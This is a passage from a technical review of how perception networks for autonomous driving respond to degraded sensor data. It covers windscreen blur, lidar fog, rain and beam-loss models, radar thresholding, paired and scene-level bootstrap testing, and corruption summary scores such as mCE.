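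They simulated many windscreens by drawing the coefficients of defocus and the two astigmatisms uniformly at random between −1 and +1 wavelength, and blurred test images with the resulting PSFs. One of the two networks was HRNet, which Google had trained on KITTI to label every pixel. KITTI's camera sat on the car's roof, so its images contain no windscreen blur. The other network, from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, performs five tasks at once: labelling pixels, finding blocked parts of the image, and detecting traffic lights, signs and vehicles.

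To validate the optical model, they measured the wavefront error of one real windscreen and applied the corresponding blur to a photograph containing a black square. The MTF measured on the square's slanted edges agreed with the model's prediction. Since the model seems to have produced the blurred photograph, this agreement mainly confirms the calculation. The refractive power calculated from the wavefront also agreed with a separate optical measurement of the windscreen, which is a check closer to the physical glass.

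Defocus had the largest effect on every measure, according to Shapley values, which divide a change in an output among the factors behind it. HRNet's expected calibration error was already 15.6% without added blur, and it rose with the aberrations because accuracy fell faster than confidence. This growing overconfidence is dangerous if a later stage relies on the network's confidence.

The study then compared four optical measurements as predictors of performance. Refractive power, the traditional one, is the curvature of W along the horizontal and vertical axes. It does not measure oblique astigmatism, which has the form W = c·xy and so has zero second derivatives along x and y. A windscreen can therefore have any amount of oblique astigmatism and still pass a refractive power test. The newer industry measure is the MTF at half the Nyquist frequency. The Nyquist frequency, one light-dark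 cycle per two pixels, is the finest detail the pixels can represent, so half-Nyquist is one cycle per four pixels.

Neither measure determined HRNet's mIoU, since windscreens with the same value could give quite different results. The Strehl ratio and the optical informative gain tracked mIoU better. The Strehl ratio is the height of the PSF's centre relative to that of a perfect lens, which equals the relative area under the MTF curve. The optical informative gain, which the study introduced, uses the area under the squared MTF and so reflects the shape of the whole PSF. Results for CARIAD's network also varied less among windscreens with the same Strehl ratio than among those with the same half-Nyquist MTF.

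Agreement between two networks does not show that the result holds for any architecture, and Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor offer that claim only as a hypothesis. The random coefficients do not follow the distribution found in factory-made windscreens, so the results describe sensitivity over a chosen range rather than the performance of a fleet. The blur was also applied to recorded images, which already contained the original camera's noise.

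### What the group found next

MTF is also an unreliable test of a windscreen on its own, because the windscreen's effect depends on the camera lens. Wolf, Ulrich and Braun measured slanted edges with a camera, with and without a real windscreen in front of it. The windscreen lowered the MTF from 52% to 39% at the top and bottom edges of the target, but raised it from 45% and 47% to 52% and 54% at the left and right edges, because it partly corrected the lens's own focus error. Engineers often predict a whole system's MTF by multiplying the MTFs of its components, but this method cannot predict such an increase because a windscreen's own MTF cannot exceed 100%. A supplier who tests windscreens without the camera may therefore reject good ones and pass bad ones.

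The group later used A2D2, a public driving dataset whose images were free of windscreen blur. In *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024) trained a segmentation network on 5,400 of these images with simulated aberrations and tested it on another 1,350. They used Chatterjee's rank correlation, which approaches 1 when one quantity is a function of the other, even a nonlinear one, to measure how well each optical quantity predicted mIoU. The correlation was 0.75 for both the Strehl ratio and the optical informative gain, and 0.54 for the MTF at half-Nyquist.

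Half-Nyquist MTF worked well for small aberrations but failed for large ones, because the MTF of a strongly blurred system can fall to zero and rise again at finer detail. This also happens with a simple average over neighbouring pixels. Averaging over four pixels erases a pattern that repeats every four pixels, so the half-Nyquist MTF is zero. Averaging over six pixels blurs the image more but leaves 24% of that pattern's contrast, with light and dark reversed, so the blurrier image has the higher half-Nyquist MTF.

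The network performed best at the average level of aberration in its training images, and slightly worse with no aberration. Performance can therefore rise before it falls as aberration increases from zero. The natural reference point for an engineer is the quality of the training data, rather than perfect optics. A sharper windscreen may not help a network trained on images taken through a less sharp one.

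The group also had the network estimate the Zernike coefficients from each image and used them to correct its confidence. Including the coefficients in the correction reduced calibration error by about 0.025 percentage points. Wolf, Braun and Ulrich argue that this gain matters over the mileage of ten million cars, and multiply the two to obtain an added safety margin of 500 million kilometres. But calibration error is not an accident rate, so the product is weak evidence about safety.

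### Can a quality score predict performance?

*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, distinguishes three ways to assess image quality: by how well an image serves a task, by how people rate it, and by a computed metric. If a computed metric predicted how well a network would perform on an image, engineers could screen degradations without running the network.

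Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared eight metrics with panoptic quality and found very high correlations for several, including SSIM, which compares local structure, and LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. In *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025) found much weaker correlations. They degraded 10,000 images in 250 ways each and recorded the responses of 75 networks. The table gives the absolute value of the rank correlation between each metric and performance.

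| Metric | Panoptic segmentation, averaged over separate factors | Object detection, all degraded images together |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| SSIM | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| LPIPS | 0.93 | 0.53 |

The two columns measure different things. Wang, Zhao and colleagues calculated a correlation for each factor and then averaged the correlations. With at most three severity levels per factor, any metric that worsens at every step has a perfect rank correlation with any performance score that does the same. Such a correlation supports using the metric to order the severities of one degradation, but not to compare different degradations. In their data, strong light had the lowest PSNR of all the factors at the two higher severities, yet the best panoptic quality.

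Compressed images gave even lower correlations. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (Dremin, Kozhemyakov et al., 2024) tested almost 40 metrics on images from five encoders, and the best reached a correlation of only 0.24 for general object detection. The low correlations were partly due to the performance measure, which was the average overlap between predicted and true boxes in a single image. Even the paper's own metric, trained to predict this average, reached only 0.29 to 0.37.

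The location of the damage explains some of the failures. In Wang, Zhang and Lin's data, the correlation between LPIPS and detection was 0.73 when the damage covered the image evenly, but 0.40 when it fell mainly on the background. A whole-image metric gives damage to the sky about as much weight as damage to a pedestrian. Metrics were also better at predicting whether a network's answer would change than whether it would be right, since a network can be wrong even on an undamaged image.

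Wang, Zhang and Lin trained a metric on the responses of networks, and it reached 0.81 for detection and 0.70 for classification, against 0.53 and 0.39 for the best conventional metric. But it reached only 0.66 for detection in fog, its lowest value for any of the ten degradation types. An engineer could use such a metric to choose which images to test first, but the pedestrian claim still requires running the detector.

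For satellite images, *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) found that common metrics reacted strongly to noise, as expected, but their response to harmless geometric changes did not match people's judgements.

### Images for people and images for detectors

Camera makers traditionally tune the image signal processor for human viewers. *FreqAdapt* (2026) points out that the processor reduces raw data with many brightness levels to 8 bits per colour, which matters most in low light and bad weather. A detector may need less processing, or a different kind. Earlier work reviewed in *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025) found that only two steps, demosaicing and the brightness curve, were critical for classifying images.

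Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tuned camera image processing for object detection in *AdaptiveISP*. Their system chooses processing steps for each image and learns from the errors of a fixed detector, YOLOv3. On real low-light photographs, the detector's mAP at 50% box overlap rose from 55.6 with the camera's existing processing to 71.4 with the tuned processing. Two detectors not used in the tuning also improved, one from 57.0 to 69.7 and the other from 50.3 to 74.0.

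The system never selected denoising, even when extra computing time was not penalised. It often removed all colour from dark images, although few photographers would want that. Adapting to each image contributed little of the gain, since a fixed sequence of steps with settings optimised for detection already reached 70.1.

The same degradation of the raw image can harm a detector's performance by very different amounts, depending on the image processor's settings. An engineer who tests a detector in low light has to record those settings with the result and repeat the test when a camera supplier changes them, even if the new images look better.

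## Degrading lidar and radar data

Fog lowers the contrast of a camera image but leaves every pixel in place. A lidar in the same fog loses some points, misplaces others and records points where there is nothing solid. Fog barely affects radar, but radar has other problems, most of which arise before the sensor outputs any points.

### What a lidar point records

Each lidar point records the direction of a laser pulse, the distance to whatever reflected it, and the strength of the echo, called intensity. A rotating lidar stacks its lasers vertically, and each laser, or beam, traces one ring per turn. *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (Heinzler, Piewak and colleagues, 2019) arranges one turn of a 32-beam sensor as a grid of 32 rows and 1,800 columns. A cell is empty if the sensor detects no echo.

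Random point loss empties scattered cells of this grid, while a missing beam empties a whole row. Range error changes the distance in a cell. Motion distortion occurs because the car moves while the sensor rotates. At ten rotations a second, a car driving at 30 km/h moves 0.83 m between the first and last points of a rotation. *Robo3D* (2023), a widely used benchmark, has eight corruptions that cover both such faults and weather. The table follows the grouping in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues, 2026).

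| Group | Corruption | Typical effect on the points |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric | Fog | Distant points weaken or vanish, and false ones appear near the sensor |
| Atmospheric | Wet ground | Water reflects pulses away from the sensor, so road points vanish |
| Atmospheric | Snow | Flakes produce false points and hide objects behind them |
| Geometric | Motion blur | Points shift from their true positions |
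| Geometric | Missing beams | Whole rows vanish |
| Sensor | Crosstalk | Pulses from another lidar produce points at false distances |
| Sensor | Incomplete echo | Dark surfaces return too little light, so their points vanish |
| Sensor | Cross-sensor | The points follow the layout of a different lidar |

Abou Haidar and colleagues applied the eight corruptions at three severities to ten networks that label every lidar point. All ten lost substantial accuracy, and the pattern of losses varied with network design. *MSC-Bench* (2025) has 16 corruptions for systems that combine several sensors.

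Real lidars lose points even in clear air. In *LiDARsim* (2020), the real sensor recorded about 10% fewer points than a simulation that traced laser rays through a reconstruction of the street. Several physical factors and sensor biases determine which echoes the receiver detects, so *LiDARsim* trained a network to predict each ray's probability of returning, then randomly removed simulated points according to those probabilities.

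### How fog weakens an echo

In fog with attenuation coefficient α, a fraction exp(−αd) of the light remains after d metres. The simplest lidar fog model keeps a point at distance d with this probability. With α = 0.01 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 300 m, the model keeps 74% of points at 30 m and 37% at 100 m.

The model captures the dependence on distance but simplifies the physics in two ways. First, the light travels out and back, so the echo has exp(−2αd) of its clear-air strength, or 55% at 30 m and 14% at 100 m. Second, a lidar detects an echo when its strength exceeds a threshold, so detection depends on what the pulse hits.

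Suppose a pedestrian stands 22 m away in fog with a visibility of 50 m, where α = 0.06. In clear air, echoes from a reflective jacket are 20 times the detection threshold, and echoes from a dark coat are 5 times the threshold. The fog leaves 7% of each echo, which puts the jacket at 1.4 times the threshold and the coat at 0.4 times. The sensor still detects every point on the jacket but none on the coat, whereas the simple probability model would keep 27% of the points on each.

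Heinzler and colleagues combine the two ideas. They use each point's intensity to calculate the maximum distance D at which the sensor could still detect its echo in fog. If the point lies beyond D, they delete it with probability 1 − exp(−αD), and they turn some of the remaining points into false echoes closer to the sensor.

### Points that come from the fog itself

Fog droplets also reflect light back to the sensor, an effect called backscatter. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) explains that the receiver then registers two peaks, one from the droplets and one from the object, and the lidar reports the distance of the stronger one. If the droplets produce the stronger peak, a phantom point close to the car replaces the point on the object.

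The standard way to simulate this comes from *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021). For every point in a clear-weather recording, the method calculates the strength of both peaks. If the object's peak is stronger, the point stays where it is with a lower intensity. Otherwise, the point moves to the distance of the fog peak, plus a small random error that keeps the phantom points from forming a perfect circle around the sensor.

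*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) derives both fog coefficients from visibility V, using 3/V for attenuation and 0.046/V for backscatter. An engineer can therefore set camera and lidar fog to the same visibility in metres.

*Robo3D*, Panwar and colleagues and several other groups use the 2021 method, so agreement among their results is not independent evidence that the fog is realistic. The method assumes that a sensor's intensity readings are proportional to the power it receives. It also processes only existing points, so a beam that pointed at open sky in the clear recording stays empty, although real fog could produce an echo there.

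### Why random dropout is a poor substitute for fog

Some tests delete a fixed share of all points. Suppose a recording has 1,000 points at 30 m and 1,000 at 100 m. With α = 0.01, even the simple probability model leaves 741 near points and 368 distant ones. Deleting the same total number of points uniformly would leave about 555 at each distance, which is too few near points and 50% too many distant ones. This makes the test easier at the distances where fog does the most damage.

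Uniform dropout thins every object but preserves its outline, so it does not reproduce the way fog can remove all the lidar points from a dark coat. It also cannot reproduce the range limit that dense fog imposes. In Panwar and colleagues' fog simulation, almost no lidar points remained beyond about 36 m when visibility was 50 m.

Finally, dropout only removes points, so it cannot simulate the false points that fog and rain produce. Heinzler and colleagues found that these often form clusters at near and middle distances instead of appearing alone. A detector may mistake a cluster for an obstacle, causing the vehicle to stop. Filters that delete isolated points do not remove these clusters, and they can delete real points on small, distant objects.

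### Rain and snow

Rain models simulate individual drops. For each beam, *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) estimates how many drops lie in its path, draws their sizes and distances at random, and compares their echoes with the object's. Based on this comparison, it keeps the point, deletes it or moves it to a drop. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) splits each beam into a bundle of rays and counts how many hit drops. If enough do, it moves the point to a single drop that blocks a large enough share of the beam, or deletes the point if no drop does.

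In such models, heavier rain or snow generally produces more false points, as *TripleMixer* (2024) describes for its simulations. Heinzler and colleagues did not find this pattern in a climate chamber, where the share of false points was 10.6% at 15 mm/h, 0.7% at 33 mm/h and 4.7% at 55 mm/h, perhaps because the chamber's drop sizes differed between settings. They used a fixed share of 7.5% for all their synthetic rain. Rainfall in mm/h may therefore be an inadequate severity scale for lidar unless the tester also records drop size.

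*IDSOR* (2026) fitted a gamma distribution to the distances of false points in rain and snow. Because the points came from a simulator, the fit describes the simulated weather and still needs to be checked against real precipitation.

### Errors within the sensor's specification

Lidars also make small errors even when they work as specified. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, tested whether such errors affect five detectors published or released by 2023. They moved points in 3,769 KITTI frames by at most 2 cm, the dataset's stated distance accuracy. In a separate test, they removed 60% of the points on each obstacle to imitate a change from white to black paint. The table gives the resulting change in detections.

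| Detector | Uniform random error up to 2 cm, all points | 60% of obstacle points removed |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 9.6% | 20.8% |
| PointRCNN | 17.5% | 23.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 4.9% | 15.0% |
| TED | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| Apollo 5.5, Baidu's driving software | 6.5% | 20.1% |

TED's result of zero changed detections depends on the type of noise, since 3.0% of its detections changed when the errors followed a Gaussian distribution within the same limit. For all five detectors, Gaussian errors across the whole scene changed more detections than Gaussian errors on the obstacles alone. A test that disturbs only the points on a pedestrian may therefore underestimate the effect of ordinary sensor noise.

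Part of the 17.5% is probably due to the scoring rule. A car counted as detected only if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least 0.7. The average overlap before any disturbance was between 0.7 and 0.8, so many boxes were close enough to the limit for a small shift to change the result. The recordings already contained the original sensor's errors, so the test roughly doubled the noise instead of introducing it. Even so, some boxes moved by more than 10 cm, at least five times the largest shift in the points.

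Apollo was sensitive to even smaller changes. Removing one point in 10,000 changed 2.5% of its detections. Pham and colleagues attribute this to a filter that adds up the confidence of all points in a region and rejects the region if the total is too low.

### Which beams reach the object

The effect of losing a lidar beam depends on where the beam points. For a 16-beam lidar mounted 1.7 m above the ground, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 22 m away spans the 4.4° below the horizontal. If the beams are 2° apart, about two hit the pedestrian, and if each records six points across the body, the pedestrian has about 12 points. Losing those two beams removes all 12 points, while randomly dropping the same share of points (12.5%) from the whole scan would leave about ten.

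Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared four lidars in *MR-LiDAR*. They mounted each in turn at the roadside and had a car, an SUV, an electric bike and a bicycle pass it at 10 km/h. The "effective beam count" in the table is the number of beams that hit the target, here a car 7.5 m away. The recall figures are for a CenterPoint detector with the lidar mounted at 1.5 m.

| | 16 beams | 32 beams | 80 beams | 128 beams |
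|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beams below the horizontal | 8 | 17 | 77 | 77 |
| Median spacing | 2° | 1° | 0.1° | 0.1° |
| Recall for cars, 20 to 40 m | 17% | 79% | 90% | 90% |
| Effective beam count, sensor at 1.5 m | 6 | 12 | 72 | 72 |
| Effective beam count, sensor at 2.5 m | 4 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

The 80- and 128-beam sensors performed similarly because the 48 extra beams all point above the horizontal. Beam placement also explains much of their advantage over the cheaper models. The 80-beam lidar concentrates its beams just below the horizontal, so 21 of them hit a car 40 m away, compared with only 7 if they were evenly spaced.

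This concentration becomes a weakness when the sensor is higher. From 2.5 m, a nearby car lies below the dense band, so the effective beam count drops from 72 to 7. On a curved road, raising the 80-beam sensor reduced the median number of points on a car from 3,380 to 537, while raising the 32-beam sensor increased it from 254 to 332.

Cui and colleagues trained a separate detector for each lidar, so their results are more useful for choosing a sensor than for predicting what happens when a deployed one loses beams. A network trained on dense data might do worse when beams fail, because it has never learned from sparse data. They also excluded every frame with fewer than 40 points on the target, which left 1,145 frames for the 16-beam lidar and 3,964 for the 80-beam lidar. This removed many of the hardest cases for the 16-beam lidar, so its true recall was probably below 17%.

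The exclusion may also help explain why the effective beam count predicted how well boxes fitted their targets but had no statistically significant link to recall. The pedestrian claim depends on recall, so a test of missing beams should report how many beams still hit the pedestrian and include the frames in which none do.

### How radar produces points

An automotive radar typically sends out waves whose frequency rises steadily, and mixes each echo with the outgoing signal. The frequency difference between the two gives the distance. The change in the echo's phase from one pulse to the next gives the speed towards or away from the car, and phase differences between antennas give the direction. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual processing chain. Fourier transforms turn the raw samples into a map of signal power by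 distance and speed, and a further step adds direction. A detection threshold then reduces this dense map to a short list of points.

Radars usually set the threshold with a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) rule, which compares each cell of the map with the cells around it. Suppose the cells around a pedestrian have an average power of 2, and the radar keeps any cell with more than five times the local average. The pedestrian's cell has a power of 12, which exceeds the threshold of 10. If interference from another car's radar adds 1 to every cell, the pedestrian's cell rises to 13 but the threshold rises to 15, so the radar drops the pedestrian from the list even though the echo is as strong as before.

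Clutter (unwanted echoes from the surroundings) can have the same effect. A metal guardrail may raise the local average enough to hide a pedestrian beside it. In multipath, a wave bounces off a surface such as the guardrail on its way to or from a real object, and the longer path creates a ghost detection at the wrong position. Because the ghost moves with the real object, a tracker may treat it as real.

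### What changes to the point list miss

Most radar tests change only the final list of detected points. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) deletes radar points with equal probability and adds Gaussian errors to their positions. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) changes depths, adds ghost points and removes real ones. These tests can match the number of points that interference removes, but they cannot account for which echoes were close to the detection threshold. Randomly placed ghosts also lack the consistent movement of multipath ghosts.

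The threshold settings affect performance. Song, Paek and Kong (2026) note in *STAR* that earlier studies changed detection results substantially just by filtering the same radar data more or less strictly. Engineers therefore need to record these settings with every radar result, as they do for a camera's image processor. Settings, antennas and waveforms also differ between products. Wu and colleagues warn that a network may learn one sensor's processing instead of general properties of radar, so a sensitivity result for one radar may not apply to another.

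Testers also disagree about how to simulate bad weather. *Occluded nuScenes* adds position errors to imitate heavy rain and fog. Panwar and colleagues leave radar data unchanged in fog, because radar waves are about 4 mm long and fog droplets measure at most 0.04 mm. They argue that a synthetic fog effect would add a fault that real radar does not have. Their argument is convincing for fog but not for rain, whose drops can be millimetres wide.

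Real recordings give some support to this distinction. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists results on K-Radar, a dataset recorded in several kinds of weather. One radar detector had an AP of 50 in normal weather, 53 in fog and 42 in rain, while a lidar detector had 52, 42 and 45. The scenes differ between weather types, so the drop in rain may have other causes, but both detectors were tested on the same scenes in fog, where the radar detector scored higher.

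### When insensitivity means an input goes unused

Hou and Ohtsuki (2026), in *Selection, Not Fusion*, tested two networks that use a camera image and 40 to 100 radar points to estimate the distance at every pixel. In their own network, SemoDepth, radar can only adjust how the network processes the image. The other, an adaptation of FusionMamba, combines radar and image features earlier. The table shows how much degrading the radar data increased the average distance error.

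| Change to the radar points | SemoDepth | FusionMamba |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian depth error, standard deviation 5 m | at most 0.2% | at most 0.2% |
| Two false points added per real one | 1.4% | 33.6% |
| 90% of points removed | 1.0% | 40.8% |
| All points removed | 3.3% | 155% |

Depth error alone can't establish that the two networks are equally robust, although it makes them appear so, because a network that ignores an input is insensitive to any fault in it. If a network's estimate were a weighted average of 99% camera and 1% radar, a radar error of 5 m would change the estimate by only 5 cm, and eliminating that error would improve it by no more than 5 cm.

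SemoDepth appears to be close to this case, since its average error rises only from 1.28 to 1.33 m without radar. FusionMamba clearly needs radar, because its error rises from 1.6 to about 4.1 m without it. Hou and Ohtsuki conclude that both networks use the locations of the radar points but not their exact depth.

That conclusion leaves open whether the networks use approximate depth, since 5 m is small compared with the radar's range of up to 120 m. Shuffling the depths among the points of each frame would help to settle this, because it breaks the link between position and depth but keeps the same set of values. Removing all points is also an imperfect test, because a network trained with radar may fail partly because it has never encountered an empty input. To measure what radar contributes, an engineer would also need to train a version without it.

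Low reliance on radar may reduce accuracy when the camera image is poor. SemoDepth had a lower error than FusionMamba by day (1.18 m compared with 1.53 m) but a slightly higher error at night (2.25 m compared with 2.14 m). The night result is weak evidence because it comes from 587 frames, and a second training run of SemoDepth reduced its night error to 2.15 m.

There is much less evidence on radar than on cameras or lidar. Wang, Zhang and Lin's study covered 75 camera networks, and Abou Haidar and colleagues tested ten lidar networks, but Hou and Ohtsuki's experiment covers only two radar-camera networks on one dataset without fog, and it changes only the finished radar points. Researchers can also work with earlier stages of the signal. K-Radar includes the dense power maps, and one training method that Wu and colleagues review switches off antennas and disturbs the signal's phase. But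 few published tests use such data to measure sensitivity to interference, multipath or clutter, so an engineer who relies on radar to find pedestrians in fog will probably have to run those tests on the actual sensor.

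## Varying one factor at a time

The simplest sensitivity experiment changes one factor and holds everything else fixed. An engineer runs the same network on the same scenes at a series of severities, from clean data to conditions slightly worse than the operational design domain allows, and plots the score against severity. Most corruption benchmarks follow this plan, but they use different severity levels, training rules and summary scores, so their results are hard to compare.

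### The same scenes, clean and degraded

When foggy recordings are compared with a separate set of clear ones, a difference in score may come from the traffic, the distances or the light instead of the fog. Degrading copies of the clean scenes holds those other factors fixed. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the clean frame as a reference to separate the effect of the corruption from the difficulty that some scenes have in any weather.

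Pairing also reveals changes that cancel out in the totals. Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear images and 880 in light fog. The fog may have hidden 20 people and changed nothing else, or it may have hidden 80 while the detector picked up 60 that it had missed before. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, write the same relation for image classifiers as

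drop in accuracy = h − r,

where h is the share of images whose answer changes from right to wrong, and r is the share that changes from wrong to right. Reporting h and r separately costs nothing extra, and two large values are a warning that the output is unstable even when the drop is small.

Paired records can also guide later physical tests. Wei and colleagues took images that a classifier had labelled correctly and ranked them by the average probability it gave the right class under synthetic corruptions. They then tested the classifier on photographs of the same images on screens and in print. Averaged over 44 classifiers, the fifth of the images with the lowest average probability contained 67% of the failures on mildly degraded screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. When images were ranked by confidence on the clean image instead, the lowest fifth contained 58% and 36%.

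Many corruptions have random elements, such as the positions of raindrops. Vinaykumar and Kamasani compute the random seed from the image, the corruption and the severity, so anyone can regenerate the same test set. Because the seed includes the severity, each level has a new random pattern. Leaving severity out of the seed would let one pattern grow stronger from level to level, which should give a smoother curve for each image.

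The experiment also has to change only the intended factor. The drone study *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* generated fog from an artificial radial depth map, so the fog had a spatial pattern as well as a density. It therefore repeated the ten-level sweep with uniform fog to test which of the two caused the drop in performance.

### Reading a response curve

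As with fog, the levels should extend past the values expected in service. For example, *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) cites a drift of 0.5 to 2° in the calibration between camera and lidar, so a misalignment sweep might run from 0 to 3° in steps of 0.25°.

Average performance usually falls steadily as a corruption becomes more severe. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found this for four detectors under most corruptions. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, average performance worsened at every step for all 23 corruptions, though individual images and models need not follow the average. The corruptions differed mainly in how quickly performance worsened. Blur in the distant part of the scene raised the relative loss from 18% at the lightest level to 182% at the highest.

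Some curves have a cliff, a short range of severity in which most of the loss occurs. *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged objects, reports that two networks' scores dropped sharply between blur severities 3 and 4. It suggests that the networks can no longer use texture at that point. Another possible explanation is that the blur increases more between those two levels than between the others. Plotting the score against blur width in pixels, with a few extra levels between 3 and 4, would distinguish the two explanations.

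Curves for different networks can also cross. *RESBev* (2026) tested four networks that turn camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings. The table gives their intersection over union, in percent, for clean images and three levels of snow.

| Network | Clean | Snow 1 | Snow 2 | Snow 3 | Share of clean score left at snow 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 17.7 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 14% |
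| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 22.9 | 16.8 | 12.6 | 23% |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 21.2 | 16.6 | 10.5 | 24% |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 32.9 | 27.1 | 24.4 | 52% |

SimpleBEV leads BEVFormer by 9 points on clean images but trails it by 10 in the lightest snow, severity 1. The ranking changes somewhere between these two conditions, where the benchmark has no measurements. SimpleBEV also loses most of its score in that range, so a developer interested in light snow would need to test several milder levels.

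### Confidence intervals by scene

Neighbouring video frames nearly repeat the same test, so treating them as independent produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 labelled frames from only 150 scenes, or about 40 per scene. If each scene has m frames and the errors of any two frames in a scene have correlation ρ, the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent frames. If ρ is 0.5, this factor is about 20. The 6,019 frames carry as much information as roughly 290 independent ones, and the correct interval is 4.5 times as wide as one that assumes independence.

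*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) avoids this error by resampling whole scenes, using a method called the bootstrap. For a response curve, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 150 scenes at random from the 150, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every frame of each drawn scene, together with all its degraded copies.
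3. Pool the detections, then recompute the score at each severity and its difference from the clean score.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results bound the 95% interval.

*PlanContext* (2026), a benchmark for driving decisions, keeps all versions of a scene together in this way. *CGOcc* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) recomputes mIoU from the pooled counts in every resample, because averaging 150 separate mIoU values would give a different quantity. It also uses the same draws for both models in a comparison, so a difficult scene affects both.

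Even with paired intervals, many rankings remain uncertain. In *PlanContext*, one model beat another by 4.17 points, with an interval from 0.74 to 7.43. But between adjacent models ranked second to seventh, every interval for the difference included zero.

These intervals reflect only the choice of scenes. Retraining the same network from a different random start also changes its scores. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents in beach videos, measured the two effects separately by resampling its 71 test videos and by retraining its baselines with three random seeds. The retraining moved AP at 50% overlap by about 0.02 to 0.03 in either direction. Variation between seeds is irrelevant to a safety claim about one finished network, because the car will run only that network, but a claim that one network design is more robust than another needs several trained copies of each.

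### Curves by distance and class

A single curve for all objects can hide a large loss in one class. nuScenes mAP averages ten classes, so a 30-point fall in AP for pedestrians lowers mAP by only 3 points if the other classes don't change. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trained detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and at night. Performance fell most for buses and was comparatively stable for cars, so a curve dominated by cars would have understated the loss.

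mAP can also understate the number of missed objects. In *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a drone-detection study with matched synthetic scenes, snow lowered mAP by 8.1 percentage points but raised the share of missed drones by 15.8. The share of false detections hardly changed.

*Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, 2026) measures the farthest distance at which a system reliably detects an object, a useful alternative to a set of separate curves for distance. Applied to the pedestrian claim, this measure would give a curve of reliable detection distance against visibility, both in metres. The detector meets the claim if the curve stays above 22 m at every visibility down to 50 m.

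### Scores that summarise a curve

The best-known summary comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C. The benchmark applies 15 corruptions at five severities to test images for classifiers. Let E(s,c) be a network's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and B(s,c) the error rate of a baseline network, AlexNet. The corruption error is

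CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ B(s,c),

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. Dividing by the baseline keeps the most difficult corruptions from dominating the average. A value above 100% means that the network does worse than AlexNet.

A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean images. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the clean error from both networks:

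relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [B(s,c) − B(clean)].

Suppose the baseline's error rises from 40% on clean images to an average of 80% on blurred ones, and a newer network's rises from 20% to 64%. The newer network's CE is 64/80, or 80%, but its relative CE is 44/40, or 110%. It makes fewer errors than the baseline on blurred images, but blur raises its error rate by 44 percentage points, compared with 40 for the baseline.

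Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. ResNet-50's clean error was 23.9%, 45% lower than AlexNet's 43.5%, but its mCE was 76.7%, only 23% lower than AlexNet's. Relative corruption robustness hardly changed between the two generations.

Any baseline puts corruptions on a common scale, but the choice of baseline can change which network ranks first. Their claim that any baseline will do therefore holds only for the scaling. Suppose network X has errors of 20% in fog and 60% in noise, and network Y has errors of 30% and 48%. If the baseline's errors are 40% in fog and 80% in noise, X has the lower mCE (62.5% against 67.5%). If they are 80% in fog and 60% in noise, Y has the lower mCE (58.75% against 62.5%).

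Detection studies more often average the scores directly, without a baseline network. Common summaries are the mean score under corruption, retention (the mean divided by the clean score) and the worst score. The table applies them to two hypothetical detectors.

| Summary | Formula | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | P(clean) | 60 | 42 |
| Score under blur, noise and fog | P(c) | 54, 51, 15 | 40, 40, 40 |
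| Mean under corruption | average of P(c) | 40 | 40 |
| Retention | average of P(c) / P(clean) | 67% | 95% |
| Worst case | lowest P(c) | 15 | 40 |

A and B both have a mean score of 40, although A nearly fails in fog. A is the better choice for a car that never drives in fog, since it averages 52.5 on the other two corruptions, but its fog score of 15 should rule it out for a car that does. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their mCE metric gives all 15 corruption types the same weight.

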